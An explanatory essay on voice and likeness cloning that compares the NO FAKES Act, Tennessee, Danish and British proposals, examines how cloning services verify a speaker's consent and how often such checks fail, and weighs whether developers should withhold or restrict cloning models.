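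Under the revised text, every individual would have the right to authorise the use of any highly realistic digital replica that is readily identifiable as her. Only making the replica available to the public would violate the right, as the Copyright Office recommended, so a stranger could still clone the teacher privately. He would be liable for posting the clip if he knew that it was a replica and that she hadn't authorised it, or if he deliberately avoided finding out. Someone who shared it innocently and deleted it promptly on learning the truth would not be liable.

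The right would be a form of property, but she could not transfer ownership of it while alive. The committee added a rule that nobody could take it from her through bankruptcy or a court order. She could license it, even exclusively, for up to ten years at a time. The licence would need her signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The committee removed the May version's option for an authorised representative to sign for a living adult. Licences for children could last at most five years, would end when the child turned 18, and would need a court's approval. Union agreements that deal with replicas would be exempt from all these limits.

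A person's heirs would control the right for ten years after the person's death. They could then renew it in five-year steps, up to a total of 70 years, by showing that they were still using the person's voice or likeness publicly. This would matter mainly to celebrities' estates.

### When the toolmaker would be liable

A company would be liable under the NO FAKES Act for offering a product that is "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. It would also be liable if the product had little other commercial purpose, or if the company marketed it for making such replicas. Someone who published a fine-tuned clone of a named singer without her permission would probably be liable.

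A general zero-shot service would probably fall outside the clause if it doesn't advertise unauthorised copies of particular people, because it will clone anyone whose clip a customer uploads, and many customers clone themselves or people who have agreed. The bill would then shield the service from liability for what its customers publish. Models that need only a few seconds of audio have the least need to be built around any one person, so the clause misses the kind of cloning that most threatens the teacher.

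Tennessee's clause may reach further because it covers any tool whose primary purpose or function is producing an individual's voice or likeness without authorisation, even if the maker has no specific person in mind. The teacher could argue that a service with no consent check fits this description. The operator would reply that the service's primary function is cloning voices, usually with permission. A developer that releases an open-weight model could make the same argument but would find it harder to show how people use the model.

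### Takedown, counter-notice and damages

The NO FAKES Act would let the teacher send a signed notice to the platform that carries the clip. The platform would have to remove the clip as soon as technologically and practically feasible, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a fixed deadline of 48 hours. A site built around users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that matched the clip's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file.

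Whoever posted the clip could object by sending a counter-notice. He would have to sign it by hand in front of a notary, give his address and telephone number, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. After at least 14 days, the platform could restore the clip unless she had sued, but it would not have to.

If she sued the stranger and won, she could recover $5,000 for each work, or her actual losses plus his profits if that came to more. The $5,000 would rise to $25,000 for a company that isn't an online service, and for a platform that had tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules. A platform that hadn't tried would owe $5,000 for every display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 a work. If each viewing counts as a display, 150 viewings would reach the maximum. Courts could add punitive damages for malice, fraud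 or a knowing violation, and a losing defendant would pay her legal fees.

Several smaller provisions would help her too. She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the clip, or should have discovered it, while New York's publicity statute gives her one year from publication. The stranger couldn't avoid liability by labelling the clip as AI-generated. In the version introduced in May, she could get a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge's approval, ordering the platform to identify him. A private person with a small claim may need this provision most, because she can't sue the stranger without knowing who he is.

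### Two blocks in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then tried to pass it without a full debate, a procedure that any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it on 30 September and again on 17 November. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) connects the September block to a long dispute between the two over how to regulate AI.

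Cruz sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on deepfakes, but he generally wants light federal regulation of AI. In 2025 he supported a freeze on state AI laws, which Blackburn helped to defeat, and proposed letting companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. From that standpoint, a nationwide right to sue, with awards of up to $750,000, is a heavy burden on a young industry. Supporters can answer that the bill spares general-purpose tools and penalises platforms mainly for ignoring notices. This answers the objection well for a cloning service, but less well for a small website that would have to handle the notices.

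The Senate's leaders could schedule an ordinary vote, but that takes up floor time and would probably need 60 senators to end debate. Unless both the Senate and the House pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it dies, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and take it back through committee. Two of them, Thom Tillis and Dick Durbin, did not seek re-election and leave the Senate that month. The unanimous committee vote would have no legal effect in the next Congress, though a new committee might find it persuasive.

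### The argument over free speech

The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act argue that existing law protects people unevenly, and that cheap cloning has made this a problem for everyone. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, who wants to protect people "whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington". The child is the better example because Hanks could already sue an advertiser that used his face, while an unknown 13-year-old whose classmates circulate a fake of her may have no publicity claim.

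The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, objects that the bill would restrict expression based on its content. Films, teaching and political commentary often depict real people without their permission, and a realistic imitation may serve the work's purpose. FIRE also argues that the law already covers the worst uses through claims such as defamation and fraud.

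The bill answers some of this with exceptions for news, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and documentary or biographical works, including partly fictional ones that don't pass for authentic recordings. None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. A filmmaker still can't be sure that a judge will consider her satire "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, as the bill requires. Even if she wins, she recovers her legal fees only when the suit was brought in bad faith, so a threat to sue might be enough to make her cut the scene.

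Supreme Court decisions could help either side in a challenge to the NO FAKES Act. In 1977 the Court let a state protect a human cannonball whose entire act a television station had broadcast, but that case involved a real performance and its commercial value. In 2012 it struck down a law against lying about military medals, because a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely by being false. The Act would probably be easiest to defend in court when a realistic fake attributes invented words to a private person. It would be harder to defend against a filmmaker who had clearly labelled a replica as fiction, because the label wouldn't count in her favour under the bill.

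FIRE's point about existing law has limits in the teacher's case. Defamation law would cover a clip that made her seem to abuse children, but it might not cover one that merely embarrassed her. Section 230 also generally protects the platform from defamation claims over users' posts. A law against deception alone would be too narrow, because it would not cover the Grok images, which humiliated women without deceiving anyone.

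The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has argued that earlier versions of the bill would push platforms to remove lawful speech by imposing heavy penalties, require filters to match uploads against digital fingerprints, and expose anonymous critics by making subpoenas easy to get.

If a pupil filmed a teacher really shouting abuse at a class, she could claim that the video was a replica. The platform couldn't easily tell, so its safest choice would be to remove the video. To contest this, the pupil would have to file a counter-notice, which means visiting a notary and revealing his name and address to her, and even then the platform could refuse to restore the video. She would risk a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice, but he would have to sue to collect it. The counter-notice is the sponsors' main response to this problem, and Rep.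 Salazar's office describes it as a way to protect free speech better in *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act*. A platform that reasonably believed the video was genuine would also owe only her actual losses if it turned out to be fake.

The bill's defenders can also reply that it requires platforms only to match copies of something already reported, not to inspect uploads for unknown replicas. That makes the EFF's warning about filters weaker than its warning about removals. The bill makes removal much easier to request than restoration, but it could protect the teacher without requiring a notary. Congress could let the uploader sign electronically, require the platform to restore a video if the teacher doesn't sue, and have a judge review requests to identify a user. Judicial review would slightly delay the teacher's effort to identify the stranger,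 but her case is strong enough that a judge would probably approve the request.

### Denmark's proposal

Denmark wants to add protection against replicas to its copyright act. In 2025 its culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, published an agreement among nine political parties to create two rights. One would protect everyone against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, such as voice and appearance. The other would protect performers against imitations of their performances.

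Denmark's proposal was still a bill in October 2026, although some articles describe it as a law already passed. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented it to parliament on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported the same day that it still needed parliament's approval. The confusion may come from the earlier draft, which was due to take effect on 31 March 2026, according to AEPO-ARTIS's unofficial translation, *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025). The European Commission gave its opinion on that draft in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* (2026).

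The general right in the draft would suit the teacher well because it covers every natural person, including foreign nationals, and doesn't require fame or a commercial purpose. But the draft has no criminal penalty. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a note by a Swedish law firm, explains that the person imitated has to take the matter to the civil courts herself, and that they can order the removal of the copies. Stampe's main aim is to make platforms act faster, so that fewer people have to go to court.

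Satire would remain lawful, though Stampe concedes that its limits will be hard to define and expects judges to define them. After somebody turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, she told B.T. that she found it invasive, even though it might be labelled satire.

The 2025 draft withdrew the satire exception where an imitation amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or important interests. The Danish think tank Justitia objected that Danish law doesn't clearly define misinformation, according to a question put to the minister in the Danish parliament. The objection is serious because a satirist could lose her protection if some viewers missed the joke. Something similar happened to the Italian programme that dubbed Enrico Mentana.

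Another parliamentary question (Folketinget, 2025) concerned an objection by Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright professor who considers the Danish bill and a similar Dutch one the right idea in the wrong legal framework. Copyright traditionally helps creators spread their work and earn money from it through licences, while this right is meant to stop people from sharing something. The practical advantage of using copyright is that European platforms already have procedures for removing infringing material. Lawmakers could connect a separate right to similar procedures, but that would take more work. Rønde (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, supports the bill as a starting point for the whole European Union because it would keep people in control of their identities when impersonation is easy.

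### The campaign in Britain

Britain has no general right in one's voice or face. Celebrities can sue for "passing off", but they have to show that they have a commercial reputation with the public and that the defendant misled people into thinking they had endorsed a product. The teacher could show neither. Parliament has gone further on sexual images. A 2025 Act made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody shares it.

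Save Our Voices Now, the campaign that film stars backed in August 2026, wants AI developers to have to prove that the people they copy consented. The government had already asked whether people had enough control over digital replicas, in a consultation on copyright and AI that opened in December 2024, but it had not created a new right by the time the campaign began. Shifting the burden of proof would help the teacher more against a company than against the stranger, who would be unlikely to claim that she had agreed.

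### Who could sign the right away?

Supporters of a property right want people to be able to sell or license the use of their voices. In the 1953 chewing-gum case that gave the right of publicity its name, a transferable right let a company that had paid for exclusive use of a baseball player's picture stop a rival from using it. An actor can charge more for an exclusive licence if the buyer can enforce it. The NO FAKES Act would let a record company sue over replicas of a singer it has under exclusive contract, which would help singers who can't afford a lawsuit.

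The danger is that people will sell too much control over their voice and face. Tennessee's law makes the right freely assignable, so a young singer there could permanently sign over control of her voice in her first recording contract. She might then need the company's permission to license her own clone. If the company went bankrupt, as Lovo did, its creditors might sell the right to a stranger.

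A personality or privacy right works differently. China's Civil Code, which the Beijing court applied to the audiobook narrator's voice, doesn't let people give up, transfer or bequeath their personality rights. They can still license their image and voice, and can end a fixed-term licence early for good reason, though they may have to compensate the other side. New York's sections 50 and 51 also protect a personal right, which ends when the person dies. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent to the use of their data at any time. But a film studio may hesitate to build a long series around a replica if the actor can change her mind.

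The NO FAKES Act takes a middle course. The teacher could not sell her right, but she could license it exclusively for ten years, and the licensee could authorise replicas within the terms she had signed. American law generally accepts electronic signatures, so a social network might try to obtain a licence through its terms of service. It would still have to describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and "any purpose" would probably be too vague. A clause in her employment contract allowing her school to make lesson videos with her clone might well be specific enough. California's rule would then protect her better, because it would make the clause unenforceable if the description was too vague and nobody had negotiated it for her.

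A personality right serves the teacher better on the whole. She has no use for a right she can sell, and she would lose control of her voice if she signed a broad licence without understanding it. She needs a minimum award, a way to identify the stranger and a claim that covers non-commercial fakes, and a legislature can attach all of these to a right she cannot sell.

Calling the right property has one practical advantage for her in the United States, because Section 230 doesn't protect platforms in intellectual-property cases. The May version of the NO FAKES Act states that it is an intellectual-property law, which avoids the dispute over whether publicity claims qualify. But Congress can also make exceptions to Section 230, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018, so it could let her sue the platform without making her voice something she can sell.

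## What counts as consent to be cloned, and can a service check it?

Consent to be cloned means that the person herself agrees, knowing who will use the copy, for what, for how long and for what pay, and that she can change her mind later. A service can check only a small part of this. Stricter services can verify, with some errors, that the voice in the reference clip belongs to someone who has just read a sentence of agreement aloud, but not that she understood what the customer would do with her clone. Weaker services only ask the customer to tick a box.

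### What she would have to agree to

Consent has to come from the person imitated. In the Beijing case, the company that owned a narrator's audiobook recordings could not license a copy of her voice, and a school can't license a copy of a teacher's voice just because it filmed her. The request also has to mention cloning. Linnea Sage says she agreed to make recordings for Lovo's buyer, but that nobody asked her about a clone.

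Describing the uses is harder. Suppose the teacher's school wants a clone of her to read out lessons. She might allow it for this year's chemistry lessons, for the school's own pupils, until 31 July, for a fixed fee, and only with scripts she has approved. If the school then wanted the clone to phone parents about unpaid fees, it would have to ask her again. A clause allowing "any school purpose" might cover both uses, though she probably wouldn't have thought of the phone calls when she signed.

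Narrow consent terms take time to negotiate, and someone who wants to earn money from a stock voice can't approve every script. Broad consent can be valid if she knows how broad it is, but she then needs other protection, such as a list of forbidden uses and a quick way to withdraw. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give.

### The terms performers have won

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and broadcasters, negotiated terms for digital replicas in its 2023 contract with film and television studios, after a strike of almost four months. A studio needed the actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If it made the replica while employing her on a film and used it for more scenes in that film, it had to pay her for the days she would otherwise have worked. If it built a replica from existing material without employing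 her, it had to negotiate a fee with her, and the contract set no minimum.

The union's video-game contract, which members ratified in July 2025 after a strike of almost a year, lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies can't generate new material with their replicas. Without that right, an employer could keep using clones of the striking performers.

In 2024, the union made an agreement on advertising with Narrativ, an online marketplace for voice replicas. The actor must consent to each advertisement and sets her own price, which can't be lower than the union's minimum for audio commercials. Sacra's *ElevenLabs risks alienating voice actors and unions* mentions this deal and an earlier one with Replica Studios, and concludes that unions want contracts to govern consent, use and pay, rather than a ban on AI voices. The terms support that conclusion, but they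 bind only the companies that signed.

### Renting out a voice

People can also license their own clones without a union. ElevenLabs' Voice Library lets customers use other people's voices. According to ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?*, the owner of a voice earns money when customers use it, and can publish only a fine-tuned "professional" clone, not an instant one. Voice123, a marketplace for voice actors, tells its members that they can set a rate per 1,000 characters of text and add live moderation of what customers type.

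Pay by the character can be low. At a hypothetical rate of 10 cents per 1,000 characters, the owner of a cloned voice would earn $50 when the clone reads a 500,000-character novel. Reading the novel herself would produce about nine hours of finished audio, and professional narrators commonly charge a few hundred dollars for each hour. The clone needs no further work from her and can read for many customers at once. But she doesn't know in advance what it will read, so she is consenting to a category of uses.

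ElevenLabs doesn't let a customer make a professional clone of another person's voice, even with permission. The speaker has to make it on her own account, and can then share it privately through a link (ElevenLabs, *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*). This is a sensible design because the speaker controls the account and can later withdraw the voice.

### From a ticked box to an identity document

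A ticked consent box gives the service only the customer's promise that the person being cloned has agreed. That promise can help the service close the customer's account or defend itself in court, but a stranger who wants to clone someone without consent will tick the box anyway.

A slightly stricter check requires a record of the speaker's name and email address. Speechify used to accept this from developers who built its cloning into their own products. Speechify's *voice cloning ethics* describes this requirement as making consent a precondition of cloning, but the customer supplied both details, so the stranger could have entered his own email address under the teacher's name.

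A spoken statement of consent is much stronger if the service compares the voice with the reference clip. If a stranger reads the sentence himself, the comparison should fail. A new phrase each time is safer than a fixed one because nobody can have recorded it earlier. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the current procedure for developers. Speechify issues a phrase that expires quickly and works only once, checks the words as well as the voice, and keeps the recording as evidence.

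Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, has proposed using the consent recording itself as the reference clip. In its *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), a language model writes two new sentences for each session, one that gives consent and names the cloning model and another that adds a variety of speech sounds. The speaker reads them into a microphone, and the software clones her voice from that recording. Because models now need only a few seconds of speech, the service doesn't have to accept uploaded clips, so a stranger couldn't upload audio from a school video. Honest customers couldn't use old recordings either, unless the service relaxed the rule.

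An identity document links the customer or the speaker to a legal name but doesn't show that the speaker agreed to be cloned, so it works best alongside a spoken statement or when the speaker can't make one. ElevenLabs has said that customers making a professional clone get ten seconds to read a prompt and five attempts in all, after which they have to ask staff to verify them manually. The ElevenLabs software documentation that Tessl republishes allows for supporting documents in that manual process. Keeping passports with voice samples makes a service an attractive target for thieves.

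### What the services ask for now

| Service | Evidence of consent | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, instant custom voice | A fixed sentence, recorded by the speaker | Customers in a private preview |
| OpenAI, voices from recordings | A fixed sentence, matched to the sample | Eligible customers, up to 20 voices each |
| Speechify, for developers | A new phrase each time, matched to the sample | Paying customers |
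| ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* | The customer's confirmation (accounts differ on any further check) | Customers with about 10 seconds of audio or more |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | A prompt read aloud, matched to the sample | People cloning their own voice |

The fixed consent sentences cover very little. Google's English version includes the words "I consent to Google using this voice to create a synthetic voice model", and OpenAI's is the same apart from the company's name. Neither mentions the customer who will use the clone, what it will say, or when permission ends, and Google doesn't let customers substitute their own script. Customers can agree those terms with the speaker in a separate contract, but the service doesn't check it. Microsoft's required statement covers a little more, because the speaker acknowledges that the particular customer will create and use a synthetic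 version of her voice.

ElevenLabs gives conflicting accounts of how it checks consent for instant clones. Its general guide to cloning states that both instant and professional clones include a "voice-captcha" step. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes this as comparing the uploaded sample with a live reading of a newly generated script, and adds that the company also blocks cloning of some public figures. But its instructions to customers for making an instant clone are to upload audio, confirm that they have "the right and consent", and click save. ElevenLabs may ask for the captcha only in some cases. The teacher's ten seconds of audio just meet the minimum for an instant clone, so it matters to her whether the captcha is always required.

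Face-cloning services have a similar gap. HeyGen has let developers create a talking avatar from a single headshot since April 2026. It describes a procedure for collecting the subject's approval as "available", which a developer could read as optional.

### The 2025 test of six products

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an independent test of six voice-cloning services: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its investigators tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly accessible audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), so the test closely resembled how a stranger would clone someone's voice. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and that weak safeguards might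 break existing consumer-protection law. IT Brew (2025) names the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which required only a ticked box or a similar declaration. Descript required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports considered it easy to get round.

ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, used voice captchas and blocked certain voices, Biometric Update reported. Both accounts can be true if the captcha applied only to professional clones at the time.

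These results are out of date. Speechify switched off its name-and-email route on 23 September 2026, giving developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unverified cloning a safety liability. Lovo is bankrupt, and Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on as many products since. Newer evidence is mostly companies' descriptions of their own checks, which don't show how often those checks fail.

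### A million invented customers

Suppose a million people sign up for a service that matches a spoken statement to the reference clip, and 1% of them want to clone someone without permission. The matcher wrongly accepts 2% of these impostors and wrongly rejects 3% of honest customers. These figures are invented.

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 = 200 \text{ wrongful clones}$$

$$990{,}000 \times 0.03 = 29{,}700 \text{ honest customers refused}$$

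If the service relied on a ticked box, all 10,000 dishonest customers would get their clones. The matcher stops 9,800 of them, but it also rejects about three honest customers for each one it stops. That seems worthwhile, since an honest customer loses a few minutes and a victim could lose her job. But three quarters of the people rejected are honest, so a service that banned everyone who failed would mostly ban innocent people.

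Allowing retries helps both honest customers and impostors. If each attempt were independent, an impostor with five attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which would give 961 wrongful clones instead of 200. Almost no honest customers would fail five times. Real attempts aren't independent, because a customer with a poor microphone tends to fail repeatedly, and so does an impostor whose voice is nothing like the victim's. The true numbers would fall between the one-attempt and five-attempt results.

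A better matcher reduces both errors. In the Alania-2 trial, each error rate was about half a percent. At those rates, the same million customers would result in about 45 wrongful clones and 4,950 refusals. But the trial had only 13 speakers, and a large service would have to handle many more accents, illnesses and bad telephone lines.

All these error rates apply only if impostors read the phrase in their own voices. A dishonest customer could present synthetic speech instead, and Hugging Face acknowledges that its own proposal is not foolproof for this reason. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tried this and half succeeded, they would make 500 wrongful clones and the other 9,000 would make 180, for a total of 680, more than three times the original figure. A new phrase and a short time limit defeat old recordings but offer much less protection against synthetic speech, so a service also needs software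 that tests whether the speech is live, and that software makes mistakes too.

### Sora's opt-in likeness

OpenAI tried a fuller version of consent, covering face and voice together, with a feature called "cameo". *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced it on 30 September 2025, along with a video generator and a social app. A user made a short video and audio recording in the app, which verified her identity and captured her likeness. She then chose who could put her in videos. She could see every video that included her, even other people's drafts, and could withdraw permission or remove a video at any time. Soon after the launch, OpenAI let users add restrictions, such as no political videos.

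This gave her more control than a single sentence read aloud, because she gave permission to particular people and could track how they used it. But Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported getting past the check within 24 hours by impersonating well-known people. People who had never opted in also appeared in Sora videos. One was the actor Bryan Cranston, whose voice and likeness were used, and in October OpenAI promised stronger protection in a joint statement with him and SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters" after Cameo, a company that sells celebrity video messages, won a temporary court order over the name.

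OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product went offline on 26 April. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to computing cost. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* also describes it as part of a cut to side projects that used too many servers, and reports a plan to bring Sora back. So the closure isn't evidence against the opt-in approach to likeness, which worked reasonably well for people who had joined and much less well for people who hadn't.

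### Children, the dead and people who have lost their voices

A spoken check confirms that a child read the phrase, but not that she understood it or that a parent agreed. Even a parent's agreement has limits, because the child may object at 20 to something her parents sold when she was eight. OpenAI bars children's voices when customers design a voice from a written description. The *Voice Cloning Consent Policy* of Velluto, a small cloning service, bars cloning children even with parental consent. A complete ban is simple to apply, but it excludes a child who is about to lose her speech to illness. A service could make an exception for her if it required a doctor's letter and had a person review the request.

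The dead can't read a phrase, so a strict live check rules out cloning them. Velluto instead requires authorisation from the estate, which a service can check only through documents. Heirs may disagree, or may want money from uses the dead person would have hated, so that person's own instructions should count for more than theirs. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract took roughly this approach. An actor's consent generally continued after death unless she had limited it, and if she had never consented, the studio had to ask her representative or, failing that, the union.

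James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader in *Star Wars*, agreed before he died in 2024 to let his recordings be used to recreate the character. In May 2025, with his family's support, the video game *Fortnite* added a Vader that talked to players in a clone of Jones's voice. Within hours players had made it swear, and the publisher had to correct it. Jones's agreement covered the character, but neither he nor his family could have approved each line, because what the clone said depended on the players' prompts. SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint, arguing that the publisher should have bargained with the union before replacing work that living actors could have done.

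People who have lost their speech have a strong reason to want a voice clone, but they often can't pass a consent check that requires reading a phrase aloud. After his stroke, the singer Randy Travis could not have matched his old recordings this way. ElevenLabs' free programme for people with permanent voice loss has supported about 7,000 of them in 49 countries since 2023. Lori Cohen, an American lawyer who lost her voice in 2022, now argues motions in court with a clone of it.

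Patients who are losing their speech can consent in writing, through an eye-tracking device, or in a recording made while they can still talk. A service would have to check their identity and medical situation by hand, which is practical for thousands of people but not for millions. Many have only home videos and voice messages, not studio recordings, so cloning from short samples helps them most. Use of the clone also needs rules for when the patient can no longer communicate. If a relative starts typing the words, listeners will hear the patient's voice expressing views that may be the relative's.

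### Taking consent back

Withdrawing consent is easiest while the clone stays on a hosted service. If an owner stops sharing a voice on ElevenLabs, everyone who saved it loses access, unless she agreed to a notice period when she published it, in which case existing users keep the voice until that period ends. The delay protects a customer who is halfway through an audiobook, but an owner who discovers the clone being used to say something vile may also have to wait. A fair contract could keep the notice period for ordinary withdrawals and drop it for abuse.

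With Google's Chirp 3 voices, the customer stores the voice cloning key and can use it on several devices at once. Generating speech from the key still requires Google's servers, so Google could in principle refuse to accept it. But a speaker who withdrew consent would have to persuade the customer to delete every copy, or help Google identify her key. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that someone has fine-tuned on her voice and shared online.

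Withdrawing consent normally stops new speech from being generated but does not affect finished work. That is reasonable for an audiobook that customers have already bought. It is less reasonable for a clip outside the agreed uses, which the speaker should be able to have removed because she never consented to it. Sora users could remove videos from the app, but not the copies that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

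Stricter checks don't automatically apply to existing clones either. Speechify left existing voices working when it stopped accepting a name and email as consent, so if the stranger had cloned the teacher's voice in August 2026 with a false consent record, he could still be generating new speech in it.

Someone whose voice was cloned without her consent has none to withdraw, and she might have to convince the service that she never gave it. If the service had kept a recording, it could listen to hear whether she had agreed, but a ticked box wouldn't show whether she had. If the developer had to prove consent, as Save Our Voices Now proposes, a service that had kept only a ticked box would probably lose. The campaign also wants British courts to be able to enforce that rule against any platform that serves British users, wherever it is based.

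## Should developers restrict cloning from short samples?

A company that hosts a cloning model should check that the speaker agrees before it clones her voice. The check takes an honest customer a few minutes, and it would probably have stopped the stranger who cloned the teacher's voice. Whether developers should also stop publishing open-weight cloning models is harder to decide, because several good ones are already free to download. Withholding a new model protects people only if it is clearly more convincing or easier to use than the ones already available.

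Developers have kept cloning models to themselves, offered them to a few chosen customers, sold them as hosted services with a consent check, or published the weights. Microsoft has tried three of these four policies since 2024.

### Microsoft's changes of course

VALL-E 2 matched or beat real recordings on two standard sets of English speech in Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft calls it "purely a research project" in *VALL-E Family* and has no plans to turn it into a product or give the public access, because somebody could use it to fool a voice-identification system or impersonate a particular person. The company says any version for real-world speakers should include a way to confirm that they approve the use of their voice, and software to detect the output.

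In April 2024 Microsoft also held back VASA-1, which animates a single photograph to match a recording of speech. Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it* quotes Microsoft's admission that people could misuse the system to impersonate others. Microsoft had no plans to release a demo or product until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly. The Stack notes that Meta had also held back a speech model until synthetic speech became easier to detect.

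In September 2025 Microsoft let some users of its Copilot assistant talk to animated faces, which run on VASA-1 according to a post cited in Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats*. Users choose from 40 stylised portraits, as Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* explains, so they can't use the feature to animate a photograph of the teacher.

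Microsoft has moved further on voices. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) announced in June that customers could clone a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio. Customers must apply for access. Once approved, they upload the reference clip with a recorded statement of consent from the speaker, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026). Microsoft had called for much the same safeguard when it withheld VALL-E 2. Its claim that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible" goes too far, since every consent check sometimes accepts the wrong person.

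In between, Microsoft published VibeVoice with open weights on 25 August 2025. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers and clone a voice from a clip. Eleven days later, Microsoft withdrew the code for generating speech. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to use "inconsistent with the stated intent", but doesn't describe the misuse or how common it was. Microsoft (2025) had first promised to keep the whole project page closed until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible", a condition that no downloadable model can meet.

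The model remained available after the withdrawal. Microsoft's page still links to the weights of the smaller version. The larger one was available from another account in August 2026, and Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* includes sample code for cloning a voice with it. The terms forbid impersonating a real person without explicit, recorded consent, but compliance depends on the user.

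### OpenAI's short list

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which needs a 15-second sample. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company first used the model for its own preset voices, made from recordings by professional actors. It then let a few partners make custom voices. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI said it was holding back a wider release because of the risk of misuse, especially in an election year.

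The partners had to get explicit, informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create voices of their own. OpenAI also wanted to give others time to adapt, so that banks, for example, could stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

OpenAI has since loosened the policy. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access but limited custom voices to "eligible customers", who have to go through the company's sales staff. Any API customer can now create a voice from a written description, though OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person.

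### Developers who publish everything

Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, the company wanted to help researchers and encourage more natural and accessible interfaces. The report doesn't discuss misuse. The F5-TTS team likewise published its code and model to help other developers build on them. Both models are still available.

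Resemble AI gives away its Chatterbox model with a safeguard, a hidden watermark in everything the software generates. The company considers removing the watermark contrary to the intended use, but beyond that it mostly trusts its users. The download page for one version, *Chatterbox Turbo*, has the disclaimer "Don't use this model to do bad things." In *Resemble Text-to-Speech*, the company reports more than ten million downloads of its open models, though the number of users is far smaller because one person or automated system can download a model many times.

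Commercial interest could explain all of these policies as well as the stated reasons do. Resemble's free model advertises its paid hosting, and OpenAI's restrictions bring customers to its sales team.

### Why the person copied can't protect herself

The developer and the customer share the benefits of cloning, while the person copied bears most of the risk. The teacher gained nothing from the stranger's subscription and had no say in it. People can usually refuse to supply what a product needs, but this product needs only a few seconds of her speech. To withhold that, she would have to avoid school videos, voice messages and being recorded on other people's phones, and recordings already online could still be used.

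A developer can add one step that applies to every customer. A platform would have to examine every upload, which costs more, and a court or regulator acts only after the parents have heard the clip. Lawyers and economists often argue that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, and here that is usually the developer.

Withholding a model is also easier to reverse than releasing one. Microsoft can still publish VALL-E 2 if its fears turn out to be exaggerated, but it can't recall VibeVoice, which it has already released.

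### What restriction costs other people

Most people who clone a voice may well have a good reason, although nobody has published a reliable count. OpenAI's early partners included HeyGen, which translated customers' videos into other languages in the speaker's own voice, and a hospital group that restored patients' voices. Microsoft acknowledged that VALL-E 2 could generate speech for people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, or ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech. Because Microsoft kept the model in the laboratory, those patients could not use it.

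An approval process also affects customers unequally. A bank can wait for OpenAI's sales team to find it eligible, but a student or a one-person audiobook business may never qualify. The developer can keep using its own model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's voices while almost nobody else had access. A patient may want to keep her cloned voice on her own computer, where no company can raise the price or close the service.

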